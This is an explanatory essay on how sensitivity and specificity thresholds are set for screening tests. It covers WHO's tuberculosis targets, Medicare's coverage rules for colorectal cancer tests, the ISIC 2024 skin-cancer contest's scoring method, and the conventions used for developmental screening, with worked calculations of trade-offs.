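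The same study suggests that some of the software's apparent false alarms were correct. More than 30 percent of the people who scored above the recommended cut-offs but had a negative routine sample turned out to have TB, either on further samples or during follow-up. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* similarly reports that, of 18 people without symptoms who were diagnosed with TB over the next five years, 14 already had signs of active or inactive TB on a detailed scan at the start. A program's true specificity may therefore be higher than measured, and its true sensitivity lower.

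WHO acknowledges that many healthy-looking people cannot cough up sputum. *Trade-offs in diagnostic algorithm, population coverage, and duration of community screening* assumes that everyone with infectious TB can produce a sample, but that only 60 percent of other people can. If some infectious people can't, the pathway will find fewer cases than the model predicts.

### Settling the figures by vote

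About 45 experts, some of them from patient and community groups, rated the draft targets on a five-point scale in a single round of voting. WHO counted a target as agreed if it had 80 percent support. The group discussed the targets that fell short, and 163 people then commented on a public draft. This process was more open than those behind most of the target profiles that Cocco and colleagues reviewed.

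Two of the draft accuracy targets fell short of 80 percent agreement among the experts. The first, a minimum specificity of 50 percent for the sensitive test in the two-step screen, had 72 percent support. The group raised it to 60 percent to avoid unnecessary costs, which saves 99 second screening tests per 1,000 people. The second, a minimum sensitivity of 50 percent for the specific test, had 68 percent support. The group judged that it would find too few cases and raised it to 60 percent as well. Some members also thought it unrealistic to aim for screening at a prevalence of 0.25 percent, but the group kept that figure so that the document would stay ambitious.

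The vote on sensitivity seems to conflict with the reason for the third profile, which is that higher coverage can make up for lower sensitivity. This remains true below 60 percent. In the example district, a test with 50 percent sensitivity that reached 8,000 people would flag 40 cases, more than the 36 that the X-ray team finds among 4,000. With a diagnostic test that finds 85 percent of cases, raising the minimum from 50 to 60 percent does increase the pathway's yield, from about 43 to 51 percent of the cases among the people tested. But whether a 50 percent test is worth having depends on how many more people would take it, which neither the accuracy model nor the vote addressed.

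WHO describes its criteria as "indicative rather than absolute" and expects developers to trade accuracy against price and ease of use. Researchers still used the 2014 figures as a pass mark, and funders could easily do the same with the new ones.

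## Colorectal cancer tests: Medicare's coverage thresholds and their 2026 revision

Medicare's accuracy figures for colorectal cancer tests are conditions of payment, whereas WHO calls its tuberculosis figures indicative. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays for a screening blood test only if its FDA labelling shows high enough sensitivity and specificity. The 2021 minimums were 74 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Since 8 June 2026, a test has been able to qualify with either at least 90 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity, or at least 79 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The new rule also covers stool tests that look for genetic traces of a tumour.

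Most colorectal cancers begin as polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel. Gounder (2026), in *The Best Screening Colon Cancer Screening Test Is the One You Actually*, puts the time before a polyp becomes cancer at 10 to 15 years. A doctor can remove polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. But the procedure requires bowel preparation, sedation and a companion, and about one in three eligible Americans has no screening of any kind. People who test positive on a stool or blood test are referred for colonoscopy, so each false alarm sends someone without cancer for the procedure.

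### The rule of 2021

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set its first coverage thresholds after the company Epigenomics asked it to cover a blood test called Epi proColon. The test detects an altered gene shed by tumours. The FDA had approved it only for people who had been offered the usual tests and had not completed them. In its main trial, it found about 68 percent of cancers and wrongly flagged about a fifth of people without cancer.

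In its January 2021 decision, *Screening for Colorectal Cancer*, CMS refused to cover Epi proColon but agreed to cover, once every three years, any FDA-authorised blood test with a sensitivity of at least 74 percent and a specificity of at least 90 percent. No such test was yet on the market.

The thresholds follow the stool tests that Medicare already covered. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) detects traces of blood and is meant to be done every year. Cologuard adds DNA markers to a test of the same kind. In the trial of nearly 10,000 people that led to Cologuard's approval in 2014, FIT found 48 of 65 cancers, or 73.8 percent, and Cologuard found 60, or 92.3 percent. Specificity was 94.9 percent for FIT and 86.6 percent for Cologuard. A blood test therefore had to find about as many cancers as FIT, with a specificity roughly midway between those of the two stool tests. In that trial,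 neither stool test quite met both thresholds, but the 2021 rule did not apply to them.

CMS could cite a Minnesota trial in which yearly stool testing cut deaths from colorectal cancer by 32 percent over 30 years. No blood test had a comparable trial, and CMS warns in its decision that a marker in the blood may be a poor guide to whether patients live longer. Without such a trial, it was reasonable to require blood tests to match an existing test.

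Several commenters on the draft asked CMS not to be prescriptive about sensitivity and specificity, according to BioWorld's *Test sensitivity, specificity debated in Medicare colorectal cancer biomarker coverage draft*. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2020), which has members in the diagnostics industry, instead praised the agency for a "proactive coverage standard".

Later events supported the association's view. The FDA approved Guardant Health's blood test, Shield, in July 2024, and Medicare covered it from the day of approval because it already had a rule for blood tests. ColoSense, a stool test that detects RNA, had been approved two months earlier, but it fitted neither that rule nor the one CMS had written for Cologuard, so CMS had to reopen its policy. The consultant Bruce Quinn calculated in his blog, Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), that this process would end 25 months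 after ColoSense's approval.

### Shield's specificity of 89.6 percent

CMS covered Shield even though its specificity in ECLIPSE, the trial behind its approval, was 89.6 percent, 0.4 percentage points below the 2021 minimum. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), the update that added Shield to the covered tests lists a billing code and a start date of 26 July 2024 but gives no reasoning about accuracy.

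Rounding is the most likely explanation, since the rule states its minimums in whole percentages and 89.6 rounds to 90. If CMS rounds every figure, the actual minimum for specificity was 89.5 percent. Lowering specificity by half a point leads to about 500 more colonoscopies for every 100,000 people screened, so the rule should state whether rounding applies.

Specificity also depends on who counts as free of disease. Shield's specificity was 89.6 percent among people with neither cancer nor an advanced precancerous growth, and 89.9 percent among people whose colonoscopy found nothing. The difference was larger in Cologuard's trial, where specificity was 86.6 percent by the first definition and 89.8 percent by the second. The rule requires accuracy "in the detection of colorectal cancer" compared with colonoscopy, which does not settle which definition applies.

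### Two ways to qualify

CMS published a draft of the new rule in March 2026, and the final version took effect on 8 June. Under CMS's *Colorectal Cancer Screening Tests* (2026), a test must have FDA authorisation for colorectal cancer screening and must meet either pair of figures according to its FDA labelling. The patient must be aged 45 to 85, at average risk and without symptoms. Medicare pays once every three years. To keep its coverage, a test must also meet the requirements of any study that the FDA ordered after approval. The contractors who process claims will apply the rule from 4 January 2027 (CMS's *NCD 210.3 Screening for Colorectal Cancer-Non-Invasive Biomarker Tests* (2026)).

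CMS offered two pairs of thresholds because of the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. According to the draft, as quoted by ACS CAN (2026), the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, a manufacturer who raises one will probably lower the other. A company can therefore choose a lower cut-off and qualify under the pair with the higher sensitivity threshold, or choose a higher cut-off and qualify under the pair with the higher specificity threshold. Both pairs require higher sensitivity than the 2021 rule did, and the pair that requires 79 percent sensitivity keeps the old specificity threshold.

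HCC Buddy's *CMS NCD 210.3 adds ColoSense (0421U) for colorectal screening* (2026) lists Cologuard, its successor Cologuard Plus, ColoSense and Shield as covered. According to AGA's *FDA approves second blood-based colorectal cancer screening test* (2026), Freenome and Abbott announced on 27 July 2026 that the FDA had approved another blood test, SimpleScreen CRC. The table gives the main trial results.

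| Test | Sample | Cancers found | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Pair it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologuard Plus | stool | 92 of 98 | 93.9% (87.1–97.7) | 90.6% | both |
| ColoSense | stool | 34 of 36 | 94.4% (81–99) | 87.9% | 90% and 87% |
| Shield | blood | 54 of 65 | 83.1% (72.2–90.3) | 89.6% | 79% and 90%, with rounding |
| SimpleScreen CRC | blood | 57 of 72 | 79.2% (68.4–86.9) | 91.5% | 79% and 90% |

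ColoSense's specificity was calculated among people with a negative colonoscopy, while the other three tests' figures cover everyone without cancer or an advanced precancerous growth. ColoSense would probably score lower under the second, stricter definition, and it exceeds Medicare's minimum by less than a percentage point. *Geneoscopy seeks coverage for Colosense, but specificity a problem* (McCarty, 2025) reports that some commenters had misgivings about ColoSense's specificity compared with Cologuard's.

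SimpleScreen is closest to the limit on sensitivity. If it had found 56 of the 72 cancers instead of 57, its sensitivity would have been 77.8 percent, and it would have failed. Freenome also calculated results weighted to match the age and sex of the American population. Weighting raises sensitivity to 81.1 percent but lowers specificity to 90.4 percent, closer to its limit. The rule refers to the FDA labelling, so the choice between the two sets of figures matters when a test is this close to a limit.

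The intervals are wide because few people in a screening trial have cancer. Medicare applies its minimums to the point estimates rather than the lower confidence bounds, as the FDA did for antigen tests during the pandemic. The rule would exclude Shield, SimpleScreen and ColoSense if it applied to the lower bounds. Cologuard Plus would still qualify under the 79 and 90 option, since its lower bounds are 87.1 and 90.1 percent.

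A coverage rule based on estimated sensitivity lets some weak tests pass and excludes some good ones. A test with a true sensitivity of 75 percent has about a one in four chance of meeting the 79 percent minimum by finding at least 57 of 72 cancers. A test with a true sensitivity of 93 percent has about a one in six chance of falling below 90 percent in a trial with 65 cancers. Estimates for subgroups are even less certain. Geneoscopy's *CMS Grants Medicare Coverage for ColoSense* advertises a sensitivity of 100 percent for stage I cancer, based on 12 patients, with a confidence interval of 74 to 100 percent.

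### The exchange rate between the two options

If CMS regards tests that just meet either pair of thresholds as equally good, the two pairs imply how many more false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer. Going from 79 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity to 90 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity raises sensitivity by 11 points and the false-alarm rate by 3 points. The table shows the result for 100,000 people of whom 500 have cancer, a prevalence of 0.5 percent, close to that in the Cologuard Plus trial. It includes a hypothetical test with 88 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity.

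| Sensitivity and specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% and 90% (2021 minimum) | 370 | 130 | 9,950 |
| 79% and 90% (2026 minimum) | 395 | 105 | 9,950 |
| 90% and 87% (2026 minimum) | 450 | 50 | 12,935 |
| 88% and 89% (not covered) | 440 | 60 | 10,945 |

The more sensitive of the two permitted tests finds 55 more cancers and raises 2,985 more false alarms, or about 54 for each extra cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that ratio would be about 100 at a prevalence of 0.27 percent, as in SimpleScreen's trial, and 27 at 1 percent. Prevalence rises with age, so the ratio is lower for the 80-year-olds Medicare covers than for the 45-year-olds. CMS may not have had any of these ratios in mind, and it may consider one of its two minimums more generous than the other.

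In comments to CMS, Gupta gave the example of a test with 88 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity. It fails both options, falling two points short on sensitivity under one and one point short on specificity under the other. Yet it looks better than either of the minimum tests that Medicare would cover. Compared with the test at 79 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, it finds 45 more cancers, with 22 more false alarms for each. Compared with the test at 90 and 87 percent, it misses 10 more cancers but raises 1,990 fewer false alarms, or 199 fewer per additional missed cancer. Anyone willing to accept between 22 and 199 false alarms to find one more cancer should therefore prefer it to both. CMS's own figures imply a rate of 54 at this prevalence.

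### Joining the two points

Quinn proposed a remedy on the day the draft appeared, in Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Posts New Idea for Colorectal Screening Biomarkers* (2026). By his account ChatGPT wrote the explanation. CMS would draw a straight line between its two points and cover any test on or above it:

specificity ≥ 1.115 − 0.273 × sensitivity

A test with a sensitivity of 88 percent would need a specificity of about 87.5 percent, so one with 89 percent specificity would qualify. The slope of the line is 3 points of specificity divided by 11 points of sensitivity. At any one prevalence, all points on the line have the same net benefit, so the formula in effect sets a minimum net benefit.

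Quinn argues in part that the rule is wasteful. A company has to fix its cut-off before an expensive trial, and chance may then put the result between the two options even when the test is more accurate than one that qualifies. He concedes in *Mapping the Colorectal Cancer Screening Proposal* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) that the space between the options is fairly small, because 87 and 90 percent are close. The small gap makes the present rule less harmful, but it also means that CMS would give up little by covering the tests in between.

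The line would need limits at its ends. If it continued below 79 percent sensitivity, a test that found half of all cancers could qualify with a specificity of 97.9 percent, and CMS may reasonably want to exclude such a test. The case for extending the line above 90 percent is better. ACS CAN points out that a test would lose its coverage if its sensitivity rose from 90 to 94 percent while its specificity fell from 87 to 86.5 percent. The extended line would require a specificity of only 85.8 percent. If CMS rounds 86.5 up to 87, this test would keep its coverage, but one with a specificity of 86.4 percent would not.

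ACS CAN also argues that better chemistry or quality control can raise sensitivity and specificity together, as happened between Cologuard and Cologuard Plus.

### Different trials, different patients

Kisiel objected to comparing a single trial's estimate with figures from earlier trials. The patients may differ in age, cancer stage and how many have unreported symptoms. FIT, the comparison test in three of the stool trials, shows how much these differences can matter.

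| Trial | FIT's sensitivity | New test's sensitivity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologuard (2014) | 73.8% | 92.3% | 18.5 points |
| ColoSense (2023) | 77.8% | 94.4% | 16.6 points |
| Cologuard Plus (2024) | 67.3% | 93.9% | 26.6 points |

ColoSense has the highest sensitivity of the three new tests but the smallest lead over FIT. Its trial included only 36 cancers, so chance could explain much of this pattern. Still, FIT's sensitivity varied by more than 10 points across the trials, nearly as much as the gap between CMS's two sensitivity minimums. Requiring a new test to beat FIT by some margin in the same trial would reduce the effect of differences between patients, much as breast screening trials compare software with readers from the same period. But it would also tie the standard to a test that some doctors consider too weak. In CMS's *Screening for Colorectal Cancer-Non-Invasive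 Biomarker Tests* (2026), a page of public comments, the gastroenterologist Joe Palascak warns that comparison with FIT sets a low bar.

FIT would have failed both options in all three trials. Medicare still pays for it every year because CMS left the older stool blood tests out of the revision. *The Strange Place of FIT Testing Between FDA Label and Medicare Screening* (2026), a Discoveries in Health Policy essay that Quinn planned and ChatGPT wrote, gives a practical reason for leaving them out. There are many brands with different cut-offs, and the FDA cleared most of them only to detect blood in stool. Judging each brand against the new figures would mean sorting through decades of inconsistent studies of a cheap test that already works in practice.

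ACS CAN considers this unfair because a new test could outperform FIT and still not be covered. It wants CMS to compare tests over equal periods, since people take FIT yearly and the newer tests every three years. If each FIT finds 74 percent of cancers, three yearly tests would find 98 percent, assuming the misses are independent, and fewer if the tests tend to miss the same cancers. False alarms also accumulate. With a specificity of 94.9 percent and independent errors, about 15 percent of healthy people would have at least one false alarm in three years, more than the 13 percent that CMS allows for a new test. Comparing equal periods therefore helps FIT on sensitivity but not on specificity, and only for people who take it every year.

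### Growths that are not yet cancer

The most common medical objection is that the rule sets no minimum sensitivity for precancerous growths. Advanced precancerous growths are the polyps most likely to become cancer, and removing them prevents the disease. The American College of Gastroenterology (ACG) argued that a company with guaranteed coverage for finding cancers has no incentive to find these growths. It asked CMS to consider a minimum at least for adenomas with high-grade dysplasia, the polyps closest to cancer. ACS CAN made a similar request and cited recent estimates that removing precancers now prevents more deaths than finding cancers does. Former surgeon general Richard Carmona told reporters that the proposal did not match how screening reduces deaths (Power 107's *Doctors warn CMS proposal could weaken colorectal cancer screening standards*).

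Stool and blood tests differ far more in detecting precancers than in detecting cancers. Among the stool tests, Cologuard Plus found 43 percent of advanced precancerous growths in its trial, and Geneoscopy reports that ColoSense found 45 percent of advanced adenomas. Among the blood tests, Shield found 13.2 percent and SimpleScreen 12.5 percent. SimpleScreen also flagged 8.5 percent of people with no advanced growth, so its result is of very little use for telling whether someone has a precancer.

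Many people who get a false alarm for cancer from a stool test still benefit greatly from the colonoscopy, because they have advanced precancerous growths. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 people screened have cancer and 10,000 have an advanced precancerous growth. A stool test as accurate as Cologuard Plus would flag about 4,300 of the people with precancers, who would make up about a third of everyone it flagged. A blood test with 13 percent sensitivity for precancers and 90 percent specificity would flag 1,300 of them, about an eighth of all its positive results.

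Yet if CMS counted everyone without cancer as healthy, finding precancers would lower a test's specificity. In the same example, Cologuard Plus's specificity would fall from 90.6 percent to about 87 percent. ACS CAN wants CMS to define specificity as the share of negative results among people with neither cancer nor an advanced precancer, which would prevent this drop. The change is modest and would not exclude any type of test.

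A minimum sensitivity for precancers would be more drastic. Even a 15 percent minimum would exclude both Shield and SimpleScreen, leaving Medicare covering no blood test. Whether that would be right depends on how many people would take a blood test but no other screening test.

CMS kept the draft's figures in the final rule and added no minimum for detecting precancers. The rule also requires that patients receive information about the test's performance and the importance of a colonoscopy after a positive result, a condition missing from ACG's summary of the draft. ACS CAN had asked for patients to know how poorly blood tests detect precancers.

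Many commenters had something to gain or lose. Geneoscopy's executives and Guardant Health welcomed the draft. Mercy, a hospital group that supported covering ColoSense, already uses the test. Thomas Imperiale, who thought the draft favoured less well-established tests, led the main trials of Cologuard and Cologuard Plus. Kisiel works at the Mayo Clinic, which helped develop Cologuard and has a financial interest in it. Gastroenterologists earn money from colonoscopies, and Quinn (*Discoveries in Health Policy*) advises companies on bringing products to market. These interests don't refute their arguments, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the 88 and 89 percent test. The interests matter more for claims that are hard to check, such as how many more people would be screened if Medicare paid for another test.

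### A weaker test that people accept

The argument for covering blood tests is that they may reach people who refuse every other test, much as a less sensitive tuberculosis test can find more cases by reaching more people. But Americans with good insurance can already choose among several methods, so blood tests may also attract people who would otherwise have had a better test.

Suppose that 69 percent of adults are up to date with screening, the American figure for 2018 that CMS cited in its 2021 decision, and that they all use a stool test that finds 94 percent of cancers and 43 percent of advanced precancers. Suppose also that a blood test that finds 80 percent of cancers and 13 percent of advanced precancers brings in another 10 percent of adults. Screening would then find 80 more of every 1,000 cancers in the population. Each 1 percent of adults who switched from the stool test to the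 blood test would reduce that gain by 1.4 cancers, so the gain would disappear if about 57 percent of adults switched. Screening would also find 13 more of every 1,000 advanced precancers, but each 1 percent of adults who switched would reduce that gain by 3, so it would disappear if a little over 4 percent switched.

Blood tests could therefore increase the number of cancers found while reducing the number prevented. The real loss from switching would be greater than in this example, because many people who are up to date on screening have had a colonoscopy, which finds most precancers and removes them.

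A 2024 study used three simulation models from CISNET, a network funded by the US National Cancer Institute, to compare a blood test that exactly meets the 2021 minimums, taken every three years from age 45, with no screening and with the established methods. Compared with no screening, the blood test was cost-effective, at about 25,600 to 43,700 dollars for each year of life in good health gained. Compared with yearly FIT, it produced smaller health gains at a higher cost, even when its uptake was 20 percentage points higher than that of FIT.

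The models support offering a blood test to people who would otherwise go unscreened, but not as an equal alternative to other tests. The modeled test has 74 percent sensitivity. One with 79 or 83 percent would do somewhat better but would still find few precancers. The FDA restricted Epi proColon to people who had not completed other screening. Medicare's rule has no such restriction, so it covers a blood test both for patients who have refused every other test and for those who would readily have had a colonoscopy.

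A person who takes the blood test to avoid a colonoscopy still needs one if the result is positive. If 60 percent of people with a positive result had the colonoscopy, a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent would lead to a diagnosis in only 48 percent of those with cancer. Neither pair of figures in the rule depends on how many people have the follow-up colonoscopy.

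## Skin cancer: a contest scored only above 80 percent sensitivity

In 2024 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities, hospitals and companies, ran a research contest for programs that pick out skin cancers from photographs. It ranked the programs only on how well they did at sensitivities above 80 percent. Medicare, by contrast, uses its thresholds to decide whether to pay for a finished test.

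### The lesions

In earlier ISIC contests the images were close-ups from a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that dermatologists use on a lesion that already interests them. The 2024 contest used images of roughly smartphone quality. ISIC (2024) hoped that programs trained on them could work outside specialist clinics and prompt people to see a dermatologist.

The images came from a booth whose 92 cameras photograph all of a patient's exposed skin at once. Software then finds each mole or mark and crops a 15-millimetre square around it. The training set had 401,059 lesions from 1,042 patients (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024, *The SLICE-3D dataset*). Only 393 were malignant, or about one in 1,020. These were 157 melanomas, the most dangerous of the three kinds; 163 basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread; and 73 squamous cell carcinomas.

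A pathologist had confirmed every cancer, but doctors had never biopsied 399,991 of the 400,552 benign lesions. A dermatologist had seen them during a full skin examination and found nothing worrying. Any melanoma the dermatologist overlooked is therefore listed as benign, and a program that flagged it would lose points.

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and offered $80,000 in prizes. Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, report that 2,739 teams took part. The final ranking used 370,704 lesions from 935 new patients. These included 342 cancers, 99 of them melanomas.

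### How the score works

The score is a partial area under the ROC curve. The organisers measure only the area below the curve and above a horizontal line at 80 percent sensitivity. The full area (AUC) covers every sensitivity from 0 to 100 percent, including those too low for any clinic to use.

The strip of the ROC plot above 80 percent sensitivity is 0.2 high and 1 wide, so a perfect program scores 0.20. A program that guesses at random has a diagonal ROC curve, which cuts off a triangle 0.2 high and 0.2 wide, so it scores 0.02. Dividing the score by 0.2 gives the program's average specificity over all sensitivities from 80 to 100 percent. The winning score was 0.1726, which is an average specificity of about 86 percent.

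Jiang (1996), in *A Receiver Operating-Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic-Tests*, argued for this kind of measure because the full area under the ROC curve is not a meaningful summary when a clinic must keep sensitivity high.

### The reason for 80 percent

According to the contest rules, reproduced in *ISIC 2024* (2024), some sensitivities are "unacceptable in clinical practice" and systems for diagnosing cancer have to be highly sensitive. Kurtansky and colleagues likewise cite the need to minimise missed cancers. This justifies setting a minimum, but neither source explains why it should be 80 percent instead of 85 or 90. The rules illustrate the scoring method with two curves and a minimum described as arbitrary.

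The organisers may have considered a minimum sensitivity of 88 percent, which would have made the highest possible score 0.12. *Methods*, the documentation for a later program built on the contest data, reports that this figure appears in the notes published with the official scoring code.

### How moving the line can change the winner

When two programs' ROC curves cross, which program is better depends on the sensitivity the clinic wants. The table shows two invented programs whose specificity changes linearly between the sensitivities listed.

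| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity at 80% sensitivity | 98% | 84% |
| Specificity at 90% sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity at 100% sensitivity | 50% | 70% |
| Partial area above 80% | 0.164 | 0.157 |
| Partial area above 90% | 0.070 | 0.075 |

Between 80 and 90 percent sensitivity, A has an average specificity of 94 percent and B has 82 percent, which add 0.094 and 0.082 to their scores. Between 90 and 100 percent, A adds 0.070 and B adds 0.075. Raising the minimum sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent therefore changes the winner from A to B. The curves cross at a sensitivity of about 93 percent. A clinic that wanted to find 95 percent of cancers would do better with B, even though A would have won the contest, because at that sensitivity B's specificity is 75 percent and A's is 70.

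Something similar happened in the real contest. The winner had to flag about 51 lesions for each cancer found at 80 percent sensitivity and 98 at 90 percent. Some other entries needed fewer, as few as 42 at 80 percent and 89 at 90 percent.

Statisticians have raised this problem with partial areas in general. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas can depend strongly on the chosen range and may rest on too little data. *The partial area under the summary ROC curve*, which covers combining the results of several studies, concludes that the full area is preferable on balance.

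The shortage of data was serious in the ISIC contest. A program reaches 80 percent sensitivity with the 274 cancers it ranks highest out of 342, so its contest score depends on how many benign lesions rank above each of the other 68. If a small change to the program cut the share of benign lesions ranked above one of those 68 from half to a tenth, the contest score would rise by 0.4 ÷ 342, or about 0.0012. Less than 0.001 separated the five prize winners, so a single difficult cancer could have reordered them. Three of the five had been more than 700 places lower in the provisional ranking, which used different patients and only 138 cancers.

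### Fifteen lesions per patient

The winning program combined the images with the booth software's measurements of each lesion, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's location on the body. It also compared each lesion with the patient's others, much as dermatologists look for the "ugly duckling", a mole unlike the rest. Kurtansky and colleagues removed these sources of information in turn to see how much each mattered.

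| Program | Contest score | Lesions flagged per cancer, 80% sensitivity | Lesions flagged per cancer, 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.173 | 51 | 98 |
| Winner without the patient's other lesions | 0.165 | 73 | 146 |
| Winner with images only | 0.142 | 143 | 309 |

Without any program, a doctor would have to examine about 1,084 lesions for each cancer. At 80 percent sensitivity, the winning program flagged about 13,800 lesions, or 15 per patient. The median patient had 243 lesions. Without the comparison to other lesions, the program would have flagged about 21 per patient. A flagged lesion needs a closer look, usually with a dermatoscope, and only some would need a biopsy. If each look took a minute, the dermatologist would need about 15 minutes per patient.

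At 90 percent sensitivity, the winner flagged about 32 lesions per patient. Going from 80 to 90 percent, it found 34 more cancers and flagged about 16,400 more lesions, or 480 for each extra cancer. The average of 98 lesions per cancer is much lower because it includes the easy cancers that the program had already found at 80 percent.

These patients came from specialist centres, and a quarter of them had a cancer in the data. If cancers were ten times rarer and the winning program equally accurate, it would flag about 500 lesions per cancer at 80 percent sensitivity. The program also needs the booth and its software, so it could not work on a phone photograph of one mole. The version that uses only images is closer to that use, but it flagged nearly three times as many lesions per cancer as the full program. The contest programs could also use the name of the hospital, so Kurtansky and colleagues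 advise testing them on local patients and recalibrating where necessary.

### Devices set near 95 percent

DermaSensor is a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. It shines light into a lesion, and an algorithm analyses the light that scatters back and returns either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". The FDA authorised it in January 2024 for patients aged 40 and over, and only for lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious. The device is not a screening tool, according to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* (2024).

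In the main study, of 1,579 lesions, DermaSensor had a sensitivity of 95.5 percent and a specificity of 20.7 percent. In a later study of 333 lesions at four dermatology offices, which the company funded, sensitivity was 97.0 percent and specificity was 26.2 percent, according to The Hospitalist.

DermaSensor therefore flags about four in five harmless lesions. The FDA had seen a similar specificity, 20.6 percent, in the data the company used to tune the algorithm, and accepted it because sensitivity was high and it judged the benefit of finding skin cancers greater than the risk of excess referrals. The summary doesn't specify how many avoided referrals would justify missing one cancer, but the main study's results imply a ratio. The device found about 214 of the 224 cancers, missing 10, and cleared about 280 of the 1,355 harmless lesions. Compared with referring every lesion, it avoided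 28 unnecessary referrals for each cancer missed. The 3 percent risk threshold behind England's cancer referrals implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 32 unnecessary referrals, so by that standard referring everyone would have been slightly better. But ten missed cancers are too few to settle the matter, and a missed basal cell carcinoma does less harm than a missed melanoma.

DermaSensor's 95.5 percent sensitivity applies only to cancers in lesions that a doctor has already noticed, while the contest's 80 percent applies to cancers in every lesion that the cameras recorded. If doctors notice 85 percent of their patients' skin cancers and the device flags 95.5 percent of those, together they find about 81 percent. The contest figure needs no such adjustment for lesions that doctors overlook, but the cameras cannot see the soles of the feet or skin under hair and clothing.

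Britain also began with lesions that a doctor had picked out. In 2025 NICE allowed health services to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence. The program sorts photographs of lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancers.

### Biopsies per melanoma

MelaFind, an optical device for dermatologists that the FDA approved in 2011, had high sensitivity but a specificity of about 10 percent. According to Dermatology Times' *AI enabled devices equip PCPs to provide specialty care*, the maker discontinued it because low specificity led to unnecessary biopsies and limited its clinical use.

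Dermatologists count how many biopsies they perform for each melanoma found. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspicious lesions are melanomas. A doctor who biopsied every lesion would perform 10 per melanoma. A device with a specificity of 10 percent would clear 90 of the 900 harmless lesions, so even if it missed no melanomas, the doctor would still perform 9.1 biopsies for each. Such a device is hardly worth buying, and it is worse than useless if it misses any melanomas. Nevisense, a device still on sale that measures the skin's electrical resistance, has a sensitivity of 96 percent for melanoma and a specificity of 34 percent. In the same example, it would lead to about 7.2 biopsies per melanoma found and would miss four melanomas.

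An FDA order published in March 2026 made it easier for both kinds of device to reach the market by moving optical melanoma detectors and electrical devices like Nevisense from class III, the strictest category, to class II (FDA, 2026). New products can now use the 510(k) route, as triage software for scans does, but they must also meet special requirements for their type.

### Is 80 percent too low for melanoma?

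An 80 percent standard would be too low for melanoma programs used on patients. A program with that sensitivity misses one melanoma in five, and melanoma is the skin cancer for which a delay is most dangerous. Primary care doctors already do about as well unaided. In two studies that the FDA considered, their sensitivity was 82.0 percent for skin cancers in general and 80.5 percent in a set of pigmented lesions. With the DermaSensor device, they reached 91.4 and 86.3 percent.

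A program with an overall sensitivity of 80 percent can also have a much lower sensitivity for melanoma. One that found only 31 of the 99 melanomas in the final ISIC data, but every other cancer, would still reach 80 percent overall. The winning program did much better, and in more than a quarter of cases it gave the melanoma the highest score of any lesion on the patient's body. But it would have had to flag about 39 lesions per patient to catch 90 percent of the melanomas.

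The contest's defenders can reply that its scoring rule was a way to rank research programs, not a safety standard. Nobody had to use a program at 80 percent sensitivity, and the score covered the whole range from 80 to 100 percent. A higher line would also have made the ranking depend even more on luck, because the score would have rested on 34 cancers with the line at 90 percent and 17 with it at 95 percent. Kurtansky and colleagues call for clinical studies to find suitable cut-offs, which may differ between patients, and do not propose 80 percent for clinics. They also warn that a new triage tool could add to overdiagnosis.

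This is a good defence of the ranking, but the 80 percent line still affects what people build. The developer of the program described in *Methods* used the contest score to decide when to stop training part of it, so that part was tuned for sensitivity above 80 percent. The score gives the range from 80 to 90 percent the same weight as the range above 90, where a melanoma clinic would want to work.

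A high rank is not evidence of safety either. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* examined the entries to ISIC's 2019 contest, which included images of lesion types missing from the training data. The 25 best programs classified 47.1 percent of those images as malignant, which would have led to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

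## Autism and developmental screening: the 70 to 80 percent convention

Specialists in child development commonly accept a sensitivity and a specificity of 70 to 80 percent for screening tests. Some tests may appear to meet that standard only because researchers never found the children the tests missed. Research on autism screening has a larger gap of this kind than the skin cancer contest, where nobody had biopsied most of the lesions listed as harmless. No laboratory test detects autism, a lifelong condition that affects how people communicate and behave, so a specialist has to assess the child, and few children whose screening result looks normal ever see one. Tests for developmental delay, meaning slow progress in skills such as language and movement, have the same weakness.

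### The reasons for a lower standard

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) originally recommended a developmental screening test at every routine visit, but in 2006 it limited this to particular ages. Its current guidance, *Promoting Optimal Development* (Lipkin and Macias, 2020), recommends general developmental screening at 9, 18 and 30 months and autism screening at 18 and 24 months. It recommends tests with "good sensitivity and specificity", but its main text gives no minimum for either.

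In guidance for doctors, the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, describes 70 to 80 percent as the desired range for both sensitivity and specificity. *Evaluation of the revised Nipissing District Developmental Screening (NDDS) tool* (Cairney, Clinton and colleagues, 2016) gives the general recommendation for screening as 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, but suggests 70 and 80 percent, respectively, for developmental delay. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Screening Tools for Language Disorder* uses stricter standards, which rate anything up to 80 percent on either measure as below fair. A test with 75 percent on both measures would meet the first of these standards but not the other two.

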